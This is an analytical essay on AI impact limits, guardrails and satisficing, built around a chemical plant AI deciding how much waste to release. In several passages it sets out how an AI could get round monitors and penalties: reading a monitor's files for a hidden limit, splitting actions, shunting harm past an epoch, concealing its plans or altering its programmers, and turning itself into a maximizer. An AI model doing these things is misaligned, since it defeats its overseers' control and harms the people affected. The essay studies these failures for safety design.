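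Surviving is weaker evidence of safety if damage takes time to appear or is hard to detect. Tankov (2025) models a society that doesn't know how much carbon it can emit before a tipping point and gets only noisy signs of having passed it. People in the model are reluctant to cut emissions beforehand but fear the damage afterward. The best policy alternates between strong and weak periods as the perceived danger rises and falls. An AI relying on a noisy river gauge might alternate in the same way, and could relax its precautions after the river had already started to fail.

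### A limit that the AI can't see

Designers can create uncertainty that research on the river won't remove, by drawing the limit at random and keeping it secret. Suppose they draw a new limit every day, anywhere from 0 to 90 tonnes. The AI submits one plan. If the plan exceeds that day's limit, a monitor blocks it and the plant stands idle. The AI now maximizes its task benefit times the chance of getting the plan through:

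B(x) × (90 − x) / 90

The best choice is 40 tonnes, which with these numbers also happens to be best for everyone together. No limit drawn is above 90, so keeping the limit secret doesn't put the river in more danger than a fixed limit of 90 would. Across the same range of tasks as before, the releases run from about 34 to 41 tonnes and don't cluster at a single level.

The drawback is that the monitor blocks the 40-tonne plan on 44 percent of days, which lowers the average value to everyone from 80 to about 44. A fixed limit of 40 would do better if the designer knew to choose it. But in the earlier example of a nearly free filter, an AI with a fixed limit of 40 would leave 40 tonnes unfiltered, while an AI with a secret limit would filter everything because each unfiltered tonne lowers the chance of approval.

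Unlike a fixed penalty, the secret limit becomes a stronger deterrent as the AI becomes more productive, because the AI loses more when the monitor blocks its plan. Multiplying the task benefit by s therefore doesn't change the best release, and nobody has to know how productive the AI has become.

These advantages depend on the range of the draw and on what the AI can find out about the limit. If the draw ranges from 50 to 90 instead, 50 is always safe, so the AI releases exactly 50 in every task. If it can resubmit a blocked plan on the same day, it can start at 90 and lower the amount until a plan passes, which takes it right up to the hidden limit. If it can read the monitor's files, it can find the limit without searching.

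### Groups that face an uncertain threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes a laboratory game in which people had to act before anyone knew the threshold. The 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every member lost a further sum, usually €15. Before contributing, the students exchanged nonbinding proposals and pledges.

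Half the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and 18 of these 20 groups avoided the loss. For the other 20, a computerized wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had contributed. Sixteen of these groups contributed so little that the loss was certain. The other four faced at least an 80 percent chance of loss, and all four lost. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which the experimenters varied separately, made no significant difference.

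The density condition explains the collapse. With the threshold spread evenly over a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who buys the chip, or €0.20 with the usual payment included, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the group would do best by contributing 200. When everyone knows the threshold and the others have done their part, a player's last chip determines whether that player loses €15.

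Cooperation should therefore fail once the range is wider than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with 500 students. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten groups failed. The theory was less accurate about individuals. It predicts that players will contribute nothing when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips, but many still bought their ten cheap chips.

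Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, found a milder effect in a game with ten rounds. Groups of six had a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe when the threshold was known to be $120, and 42 percent when it could lie anywhere from $0 to $240. A warning halfway through that narrowed the range to $108–132 raised the chance to 61 percent, though with only ten groups per condition the difference could be luck. After the warning, groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range. Another $2 per person would have guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups gave enough. Human designers may also aim for the best estimate when they choose a limit.

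Several AIs may have this cooperation problem, though a single AI that counts the whole loss from catastrophe does not. Suppose ruining the river causes a total loss of 1,000, and each of ten AIs counts only a tenth of it. Each then acts on a loss of 100, less than the 160 needed to keep even a lone plant at 80 tonnes.

### Rejecting actions on a cautious estimate

Another approach leaves the AI's goal unchanged and adds a separate check on each action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a cut-off. The guardrail is Bayesian, meaning that it assigns probabilities to many theories about the world and updates them as data arrive.

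Suppose it has three theories about the river.

| River fails at | Probability of the theory |
|---|---|
| 85 tonnes | 10% |
| 100 tonnes | 60% |
| 115 tonnes | 30% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 10 percent chance that a release of 90 tonnes ruins the river. Bengio and colleagues want a guarantee that holds even when a minority theory is right. Their simpler method multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's prediction as the bound on the risk. At 90 tonnes only the first theory predicts harm, so the bound is 100 percent and the guardrail rejects the release. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent data, the bound is at least as high as the true risk.

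An agent's data aren't independent, because its own actions affect what it sees next. The method for this case ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk that any of the remaining theories predicts. In the example, the 85-tonne theory has a share of 10 percent. The plant has to stay below 85 tonnes if α is 5 percent, but it can go up to just under 100 if α is 20 percent, because that theory is then dropped.

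The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely counts strongly against a true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value, so an α smaller than that keeps the theory in the set. For 99 percent confidence that a true theory that started at 10 percent stays in the set, α must be below 0.001. With an α that low, the set will usually also contain some alarming theories that are false.

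Bengio and colleagues tested this guardrail on a game with ten options that exploded and ended if a single reward was too high. The most rewarding options were therefore also the most dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. Keeping the guarantee therefore greatly reduced usefulness in this game, and the settings that restored usefulness largely gave up the guarantee.

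The cautious set does help with tampering. One theory might predict when harm *occurs* and another when a sensor *records* it. They make the same predictions as long as the sensor works, so no amount of data from a working sensor can distinguish them. A small enough α keeps both in the set. If the theory about when harm occurs counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

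### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the caution into the agent. The agent adds models of the world to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. With the three theories above, a β of 0.8 includes only the 100- and 115-tonne theories, so if the penalty for ruining the river is large enough, the agent releases just under 100 tonnes. A β of 0.95 adds the 85-tonne theory, which lowers the release to just under 85 tonnes under the same condition.

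An agent this pessimistic might never try anything, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe. It defers more often when it thinks the mentor might do much better than the agent itself would in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help become vanishingly rare.

They also prove a safety result that doesn't require the designer to describe the catastrophe. For a very broad class of events, designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never cause one that hasn't happened before. If no river has ever been ruined, the agent probably won't be the first to ruin one, although the mentor might. The theorem assumes that one of the agent's models is true, and the ideal agent requires far more computation than any real system could do. The guarantee also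 covers only unprecedented events, so it doesn't protect against the everyday harm the plant already causes.

The agent's pessimism fades with experience, but perhaps not about the untested actions where it matters most. Cohen and Hutter show that the leading models' predictions converge on the consequences of the agent's actual behavior. If the plant has never released more than 84 tonnes, theories that differ only about higher releases have made the same predictions so far, and their predictions about those higher releases need not converge. The agent can therefore stay cautious about 90 tonnes indefinitely. But it can also become very sure that 84 tonnes is safe, and it will then keep releasing that much.

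### Does a cut-off on probability bring the pressure back?

If more risk improves the score, an optimizer will use all the risk that a cut-off on the probability of catastrophe allows, as it would with any other limit. With a cut-off of 1 percent, the plant releases 80.4 tonnes under the uniform belief and 82.8 under the triangular one. With a cut-off of 10 percent, it releases 84 and 88.9 tonnes.

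These releases are much safer than 90 tonnes under a mistaken hard limit. But if the cut-off applies to each action separately, the total risk can still grow large. Bengio and colleagues point out that a 10 percent risk on each of 25 steps gives a 93 percent chance of disaster. Learning makes this worse, because each step that proves safe allows a larger one. Suppose the plant's AI may take any step that has at most a 1 percent chance of ruining the river, and it can see each evening whether the river survived. Under the uniform belief, it releases 80.4 tonnes on the first day, learns that this is safe and raises the release by 1 percent of the remaining range on the second. After 69 days, it releases 100 tonnes, and the chance that it has ruined the river by then is 50 percent, even though it has obeyed the cut-off every day.

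The remedy is to limit the risk of the whole deployment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore uses two separate thresholds. The first is for withholding a single prediction, and it limits how much releasing the prediction may raise the probability of harm compared with withholding it. The second limits the remaining risk from everything the guarded system does. The paper's theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor whose risk over the whole deployment exceeds the second threshold. The paper adds that an AI that takes actions needs a conservative default for when its guardrail blocks an action, because doing nothing is sometimes risky. At the plant, a total risk allowance of 1 percent would hold the release at 80.4 tonnes permanently, though the AI would use up the allowance on the first day.

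Some practical systems control an average instead. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps. A second model gives each proposed tap or entry a risk score from 0 to 1, and the agent carries out the action only if its score is at or below a calibrated cut-off. This limits the expected share of steps on which the agent carries out a harmful action. The method suits frequent, minor mistakes, but it counts a mistyped message the same as an emptied bank account. An average also gives little assurance against an agent that searches for actions whose risk the second model underestimates, since such actions may be rare in the data used to set the cut-off.

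The same kind of search can defeat a cut-off on probability. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" as a guardrail for other AI systems, identifies one such loophole. The guardrail's estimate of harm can become unreliable if a question rests on an almost impossible premise. The paper suggests rejecting questions whose premise falls below a small probability, particularly if harm could result.

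Designers can also penalize risk below the cut-off, just as they can penalize impact below a limit. Under the triangular belief, a catastrophe penalty of 1,000 keeps the risk at 0.3 percent, below the 1 percent cut-off. But once the AI is about 1.9 times as productive, the penalty is too weak to keep the risk below the cut-off, and the AI takes the full 1 percent risk.

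## Harm the limit does not count

An AI can stay under its limit while the damage grows, even if every measurement is exact and the designer knows where catastrophe begins. Suppose 50 chemical plants stand on the same river, each run by its own AI, and each AI is penalized only for releasing more than 3 tonnes of waste. If every plant releases 3 tonnes, the total is 150 tonnes, well past the catastrophe threshold of 100, but no AI is penalized. The limit can also miss a harm because the measure leaves it out, as when designers measure the weight of a plant's waste but not what it contains.

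### What the allowance applies to

An allowance could apply to each action, each task, each period of time, or all copies of the AI together. Suppose each of the 50 plants fills two orders a day and opens its waste valve ten times per order. The table shows how many tonnes the plants can release without penalty under a 3-tonne allowance.

| The 3 tonnes apply to | First day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
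| Each valve opening | 3,000 | 90,000 |
| Each order | 300 | 9,000 |
| Each plant, each day | 150 | 4,500 |
| All plants together, each day | 3 | 90 |
| All plants together, permanently | 3 | 3 |

A per-action allowance is the easiest to evade, because the AI decides how to divide its work into actions. If each tonne above the first 3 adds a penalty of 6 units, a single release of 90 tonnes incurs a penalty of 522, but thirty releases of 3 tonnes incur none. Splitting also reduces a quadratic penalty of 0.05x², where x is the number of tonnes released in one action, from 405 for the single release to a total of 13.5 for the thirty small ones. If every tonne adds the same penalty, starting with the first, the total for 90 tonnes is the same however the AI divides them.

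Turner's 2018 version of AUP resists splitting in a similar way. Dividing a plan into finer steps cannot lower its total penalty, because of the triangle inequality.

An allowance per task is harder to evade, but the AI may be able to influence where one task ends and the next begins, for example by offering customers a discount for splitting large orders.

The safe daily allowance depends on how fast the river recovers. Suppose the river fails when it holds 100 tonnes of waste, and it clears 10 percent of its waste each day. If a plant releases r tonnes a day, the amount in the river climbs toward r/0.1, or ten times the daily release. A daily limit of 90 tonnes would ruin the river on the second day, and the designer would have to set the limit at 9 to keep the total below 90. If the waste never clears, no constant daily release is safe, and the designer has to limit the lifetime total.

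Designers could also divide a single allowance among the copies. Splitting 90 tonnes among 50 plants gives each plant 1.8 tonnes, but if the owner builds 50 more plants with the same settings, the total doubles to 180. A common pool avoids this problem, but every copy must report to a shared ledger, and rival companies may not agree to keep one. If each AI maximizes only its own plant's output, it also gains by releasing waste early, before the others use up the pool. Copies that all maximize the same total don't have this incentive.

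### What happens when AUP resets

The 2018 version of AUP adds up penalties only within a period that Turner called an epoch. When an epoch ends, the total returns to zero and the agent has its full budget again.

If the plant had a budget of 90 tonnes and an epoch of one year, the AI could release 90 tonnes on December 31 and another 90 on January 1. A rolling limit of 90 tonnes in any 365 days would prevent this, but the river would still receive 90 tonnes a year indefinitely. Turner's suggested epoch of a hundred years would make this doubling rare.

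The reset also gives the agent a reason to delay harm. Turner listed "impact shunting", or arranging for an effect to arrive after the epoch ends, among the ways an agent might cheat the penalty. The plant's AI, for example, could seal its waste in drums that will rust through the following year. Turner also acknowledged that the penalty captures less and less long-term impact as the end of the epoch approaches, so an agent might wait until then to act.

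He saw no easy way to do without epochs. He expected the long-term impact of making one paperclip, his unit for penalties, to shrink to zero over an endless horizon. He thought an agent that instead always planned for the next hundred years would judge the same plan differently at different times.

As a defense, he proposed penalizing any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects on its own task, compared with doing nothing. Sealing waste in drums adds nothing to the plant's output, so the rule would penalize it. But installing a filter adds nothing to output either, so the rule would also discourage the agent from preventing harm.

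AUP also does not reward the AI for undoing its side effects. Lindner and colleagues trace this problem to what the AI's actions are compared with. If designers compare the world with one in which the AI did nothing from the start, the AI has a reason to undo its side effects, but it may also undo its task. In one example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts the vase back so that the world matches the one in which the agent did nothing.

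The later version of AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the incentive to put the vase back but also removes some good incentives. If an agent leaves the front door open on its way to the shops, the wind may knock over a vase. AUP penalizes the agent for this when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. This comparison also treats earlier waste as part of the baseline, so it does not count slow damage unless designers keep a running total.

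### A series of low-impact AIs

AUP counts an agent building a powerful successor as impact, but if people deploy 50 copies of the agent, each copy starts with its own impact budget. Armstrong and Levinstein warned in 2015 that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. They suggested making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce.

An indifferent AI chooses as if nobody had switched on the other AIs, so it has no reason to take one small step in a large plan that later AIs would finish. But indifference doesn't prevent harm that adds up by accident. The AI running each of the 50 plants would act as if the river were otherwise clean, judge its own 3 tonnes harmless, and release them.

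Armstrong and Levinstein use indifference elsewhere in the same paper to produce a large impact on purpose. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Alice considers only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so her answer has very little effect. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Both give correct answers and the laser hits the asteroid. The designers want this combined effect, but two indifferent AIs can produce an unwanted one in the same way.

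The method also fails if the AIs can observe each other. An AI that assumes the upstream plants are off but sees waste arriving from upstream has to find another explanation, and its behavior becomes hard to predict. Armstrong and Levinstein call their suggestion a patch. They point out that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of more reasons why it is unsafe, which may happen before it is safe.

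Without indifference, the comparison with doing nothing fails in another way. If an AI knows that the other 49 plants will release 147 tonnes, it also knows that the river will fail whatever it does. Its own effect on the river's survival is therefore zero, and so is the effect of each of the other plants.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to one victim. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

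If imperceptible harms didn't count, the new method would make the torturers innocent, which Parfit thought absurd. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself. A dead zone in an AI's score allows the same excuse, because it counts a small release as harmless however many others add to it.

According to the main reply, the torturers do act wrongly, but Parfit does not need a special principle about sets of acts. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argued that if a victim reports mild pain at the start and severe pain at the end, some turn of the switch must change what the victim would report. Each torturer might be the one who makes that turn, so each can expect to do some harm. Julia Nefsky objected the same year that the line between one report and the next may be vague,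 in which case no particular turn has to make the difference.

These arguments lead to different penalties. A designer who follows Kagan would penalize each AI for the harm it can expect to cause. Suppose the river is worth 1,000 units and is equally likely to fail at any total from 80 to 120 tonnes. If the other plants release 100 tonnes and the river survives that amount, 3 more tonnes have a 15 percent chance of ruining it. The expected loss is 150 units, far more than the 36 units the plant gains.

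If the others release 147 tonnes, however, the river is already certain to fail. The AI then expects its own 3 tonnes to cause only the 24 units of everyday harm, so it goes ahead, and all 50 can reason this way. A designer following Parfit would also count a share of the joint damage against each plant. A fiftieth of the river's value is 20 units, which raises the total to 44, more than the benefit of the release. To work out that share, the designer has to know which other plants belong to the group.

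### Waste measured by weight

Even a shared, permanent limit covers only what its measure counts. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and can choose among several reactions, each producing different waste. Some of the waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic. The AI is rewarded for production and penalized for the total mass of waste, so the reaction that scores best may release mostly toxic waste.

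Changing the penalty weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one reaction releases 50 tonnes of oxygen and has a benefit of 475, while another releases 50 tonnes of poison and has a benefit of 476. Both receive the same penalty, so the AI chooses the poison at any penalty weight low enough for it to choose either reaction. It would accept any amount of harm that the penalty doesn't count in exchange for one extra unit of benefit.

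A stricter penalty can even make the AI switch to the poison. Suppose the plant can fill an order in two ways.

| Reaction | Waste | Task benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80 tonnes of oxygen | 400 |
| Toxic | 10 tonnes of poison | 350 |

With no penalty, the AI picks the harmless reaction. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.71 per tonne of waste, the AI switches to the toxic reaction and keeps using it until the penalty reaches 35 and the plant shuts down. A hard limit anywhere from 10 tonnes to just under 80 also makes the AI switch. Because the switch cuts waste from 80 tonnes to 10, a designer might think the limit had worked.

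The measure can also discourage improvements. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a penalty on all change would give it a reason not to use that method. AUP lets designers choose goals that reflect which side effects they care about, but those goals would have to remain suitable in every situation the AI might reach. Designers would again face the difficulty of specifying what people value.

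### How an optimizer uses up what its objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when leaving something out of an objective becomes disastrous. They describe the world by a list of attributes people care about, and human utility rises with each one. The designer can include only some of these in the robot's objective, which rises with each included attribute and ignores the rest.

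A state of the world is possible only if the total resources it requires stay within a fixed bound. Raising any attribute requires more resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot can move through the possible states in any way, as long as its objective eventually approaches the highest value it can reach.

Their first theorem shows that if the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an included attribute. This would raise the robot's objective, so it can't have settled.

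Reaching the floor isn't necessarily a disaster, since the floor may be high, so the second theorem adds a condition. For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level, ignoring the floors, must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level.

If this condition holds at every level of utility, optimizing any incomplete objective will eventually push utility below any level we name, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Without the condition, this result is not guaranteed. Diminishing returns help satisfy the condition. As an attribute grows, people typically care less about further increases or have to give up more to get them, so trades that were worthwhile at first become harmful.

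Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with an online content recommender. People care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. A system that counts only the first two raises total utility at first, but utility then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers include, and people always end up worse off than when the system started.

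### What a limit on total impact changes

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives a smaller example in which we can calculate the effect of a limit. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the value of the world is x + y. Resources allow only states in which

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

and neither attribute can fall below zero. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

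If the world starts with 3 of each, people end up worse off, since the total falls from 6 to 4.25. But if it starts with 2 of each, they gain slightly. Neth concludes that the second theorem doesn't show that optimizing an incomplete objective actually does harm, because it depends on a floor that may not be low enough. If beauty could fall to −100, the AI would give up the extra 100 units of beauty to gain another 0.07 of happiness.

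Now suppose that beauty has no floor, happiness and beauty both start at 3, and a designer limits the total change in the two. The AI still maximizes happiness alone.

| Limit on total change | Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 1 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 1.15 | 5.30 |
| 10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −1.36 |

The limit violates the theorem's condition about low floors, because beauty can't fall by more than the limit allows. It also violates the first theorem's assumption that lowering an omitted attribute always makes it possible to raise an included one. Lowering beauty now uses up part of the allowance, so the AI can stop with beauty well above any floor. Compactness still holds, since the limit only removes states from a set that was already compact.

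A limit on total impact therefore caps a loss that would otherwise be unlimited. The AI still gives up beauty for happiness until it reaches the limit, and if the limit is above 2, people end up worse off than when they started. The same happens with the chemical plant, where the loss starts at a limit of 80 tonnes.

These protections disappear if the impact measure also omits beauty. A limit that counts only changes in happiness may stop the AI from pursuing more happiness, but it allows any loss of beauty. At the plant, limiting the mass of waste to 90 tonnes still allows as much harm as 90 tonnes of the most toxic available waste could do.

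### The remedies and their demands

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete objective can be beneficial under certain restrictions. The simplest is to hold every omitted attribute constant, as in the first row of the table, where happiness rises while beauty stays at 3. If the objective also values the included attributes as people do, any increase in it makes people better off. But they concede that it is hard to keep an AI from affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

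People can also replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot may waste resources, the best result they can guarantee is no gain, which they get by switching it off immediately. If they let it run, it might make a tiny gain on the objective by destroying a great deal of something they left out of it.

The guarantee improves if the robot never wastes anything. People can then include in the objective the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. As long as the world stays close to its present state, any gain on this objective also benefits people. They have to update the objective before the world changes too much, so the robot must not change things faster than they can respond.

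Combining the two approaches gives the strongest result. At each step, people include in the robot's objective only the attributes that add the most and the least utility for the resources they use, and the robot keeps the rest fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the world converges to the best possible state, assuming that returns diminish and resource use rises smoothly.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and to know how much each one matters in every state the world passes through. People who could do that would hardly need an incomplete objective. The proof offers little help to a designer who left toxicity out of the measure by oversight.

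### What later work adds

Neth also thinks the compactness condition is too strong. No utility function with a lowest possible value satisfies it, but an AI can clearly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and any possible world where it is at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Under this condition, an AI that keeps optimizing an incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

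The condition seems easy to meet at the plant. The people downstream have some health to lose, and no amount of output would make up for losing all of it. But Neth's result concerns where optimization ends, and a limit may stop the AI long before it reaches that point. He also notes that the model does not show how quickly the harm arrives.

Listing every attribute wouldn't be enough if the designer got their relative importance wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the objective puts enough weight on meals, the AI may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

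Cross and colleagues prove that the worst result of such an error depends on the frontier, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. However little people value a point on the frontier, there is an objective that includes every attribute and still leads the AI to that point. They prove only that such objectives exist, and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

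The same theorem can be reassuring for a designer with a complete list. In the happiness and beauty example, a limit of 2 on total change leaves a frontier running from 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty to 2 of happiness and 4 of beauty. The total along this frontier is never below 6, so no mistaken weighting of the two can leave people worse off than they started. At a limit of 3, the total falls to 5.30 at the ends of the frontier, so a mistaken weighting can leave people worse off.

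Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible failures for designers to exclude them all in advance, although they accept that people can usually correct an objective to rule out a particular failure once they have identified it. In their example of a coding agent, fully describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes of data. Most such outcomes would turn out to be unattainable, so the designer would also need a list of alternatives, perhaps millions or billions of them.

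## Asking for enough instead of the most

An AI that searches for the highest score will press against any limit or penalty, so designers can also change what it searches for. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant needs a task benefit of only 300. An AI that maximizes the benefit under a limit of 90 tonnes still releases all 90. An AI that has to reach 300 with as little waste as possible releases about 28 tonnes. Its work is worth +73 after everyday harm is subtracted, close to the best possible value of 80.

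### The least impact for a set goal

The AI's problem is now to minimize x, the tonnes released, subject to

B(x) ≥ G

where B(x) is the task benefit and G is the benefit that people ask for. Naiff and Goel describe the aim of low-impact research in much the same way, as an AI that achieves something while doing as little in the world as possible.

A more skilled AI now pollutes the river less. If it gets twice as much benefit from each release, it needs only 13 tonnes to reach 300, and if it gets ten times as much, it needs 2.5. It would also turn on a cheap filter from the first tonne.

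The pressure moves to the choice of G.

| Required benefit | Release (tonnes) | Benefit minus everyday harm |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 28 | +73 |
| 400 | 40 | +80 |
| 500 | 54 | +71 |
| 600 | 71 | +32 |
| 675 | 90 | −45 |
| 700 | 100 | −100, and the river fails |

Going from 300 to 400 takes 12 more tonnes, but going from 600 to 700 takes 29 more and ruins the river. An owner who keeps asking for slightly more will eventually ruin it without any prompting from the AI. Turner's proposal to raise AUP's impact budget in steps had the same problem. A reader warned him that it invited greedy human reasoning, and he agreed.

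Asking for certainty also raises the release. Suppose the benefit varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 50. Releasing 28 tonnes then produces a benefit of at least 300 only half the time. If the owner wants a 99.9 percent chance of reaching 300, the AI has to release 47 tonnes. If the owner wants the chance of falling short to be only one in a million, it has to release 60.

A fixed goal also leads to the most harm when the task is hardest. In the range of tasks used earlier, the benefit of the first tonne varies from 6 to 14. At 14, the AI reaches the goal of 300 by releasing 23 tonnes. At 8, it needs 60 tonnes, which do 480 units of everyday harm, and below about 7.7 it can't reach the goal at all. A charge per tonne has the opposite effect, because the AI then releases the least waste on tasks where waste brings the least benefit. Designers who set a fixed goal should therefore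 also keep a hard limit, and let the AI report when it can't reach the goal within that limit.

### Driving impact toward zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *Soft optimizer* that an AI like this is still trying as hard as it can. Asked to paint one car pink with little impact, it would search through strange plans to lower the twentieth decimal place of its impact. If the measure of impact has even a subtle flaw, this search may well find it. Both options in the earlier choice at the plant bring a benefit above 300, so if the measure counted only the mass of waste, the AI would choose 10 tonnes of poison over 80 tonnes of oxygen.

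Broader impact measures have stranger flaws. *Low impact* considers an AI that has to cure cancer while keeping the world close to how it would have been otherwise. The AI might kill enough people to hold the annual death rate steady, alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or set up a weather-control system so that its later actions can't disturb the weather. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI that has tipped the Earth very slightly off balance, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone would have a trivial impact compared with that shift if impact means mass displaced.

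Turner replied in 2018 that trying as hard as possible is itself impactful, because a real machine uses energy to deliberate. An AUP agent that took this into account might make its own search less intense. He labeled this heavy speculation, thought that the incentive to self-modify could cause its own problems, and said he didn't know how to reason about it.

Turner's design, AUP, answers some of the examples more directly because it gives an agent no credit for undoing its effects. The agent could still prepare in advance. Turner gave the example of an agent that expects people to react strongly to its plan, and first tries to reduce their reaction or conceals what it is doing. An agent with a fixed goal has more reason to do this than one with a penalty, because it can't fall back on doing nothing and has to take the plan with the lowest measured impact, however odd.

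Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to reduce it. The plant's owner could ask for a benefit of at least 300 with at most 35 tonnes of waste, and give no credit for releasing less. Any release from 28 to 35 tonnes would then meet the request.

### Good enough leaves the choice open

A satisficer is an AI that accepts any plan that meets a standard. If the only standard at the plant is a benefit of at least 300, every release from 28 to 212 tonnes meets it, and releases in more than half of that range ruin the river. The range extends that high because the benefit falls only slowly after its peak at 120 tonnes.

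An AI that gets one point for reaching 300 and nothing for going further isn't a satisficer. It would still maximize its probability of getting the point, like the earlier AI that made spare batches. A real satisficer accepts any plan with, say, at least a 95 percent chance of success. But, as *Soft optimizer* points out, that includes a plan with a 99.999999 percent chance, even if the plan takes extreme measures.

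Armstrong gave an example of how little the rule excludes. An AI can satisfy its goal by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, or it could first send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. The goal gives it no reason to prefer either plan.

One plan that meets the requirement is to become a maximizer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer facing a complicated task can either work out a strategy itself or turn itself into a maximizer, which will then find one. A maximizer expects to do at least as well by the same standard, so if the change is easy to make, it is an easy way to satisfice. The plant's AI might install software that maximizes production. The plant would then release 120 tonnes and deliver a benefit of 720, above the 300 required.

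A reader of Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer can meet her standard only by becoming a maximizer. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. A coin toss gives her either 8 paperclips or an offer of 9, which she can refuse to get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is too few. As a maximizer she would refuse it and get 10, so she expects 9, which is enough.

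Other readers pointed out that a satisficer that chooses a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without changing itself. They also noted that a satisficer that already expects to meet its standard gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. Armstrong replied that it loses nothing either. His title makes a stronger claim than he needs, since there is no assurance that an AI indifferent to becoming a maximizer won't become one.

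Choosing at random among the acceptable options gives some assurance. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. Suppose 100 situations show a reward of at least 0.8, but in 10 of them the signal is false and the true reward is zero. An agent that spends equal time in all 100 gets an average true reward of at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A maximizer may settle in a false situation because it has the highest signal, and get nothing. The general guarantee rules out this worst case but is weak, because an agent typically can't spend all its time in high-reward situations.

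### Sampling from trusted plans

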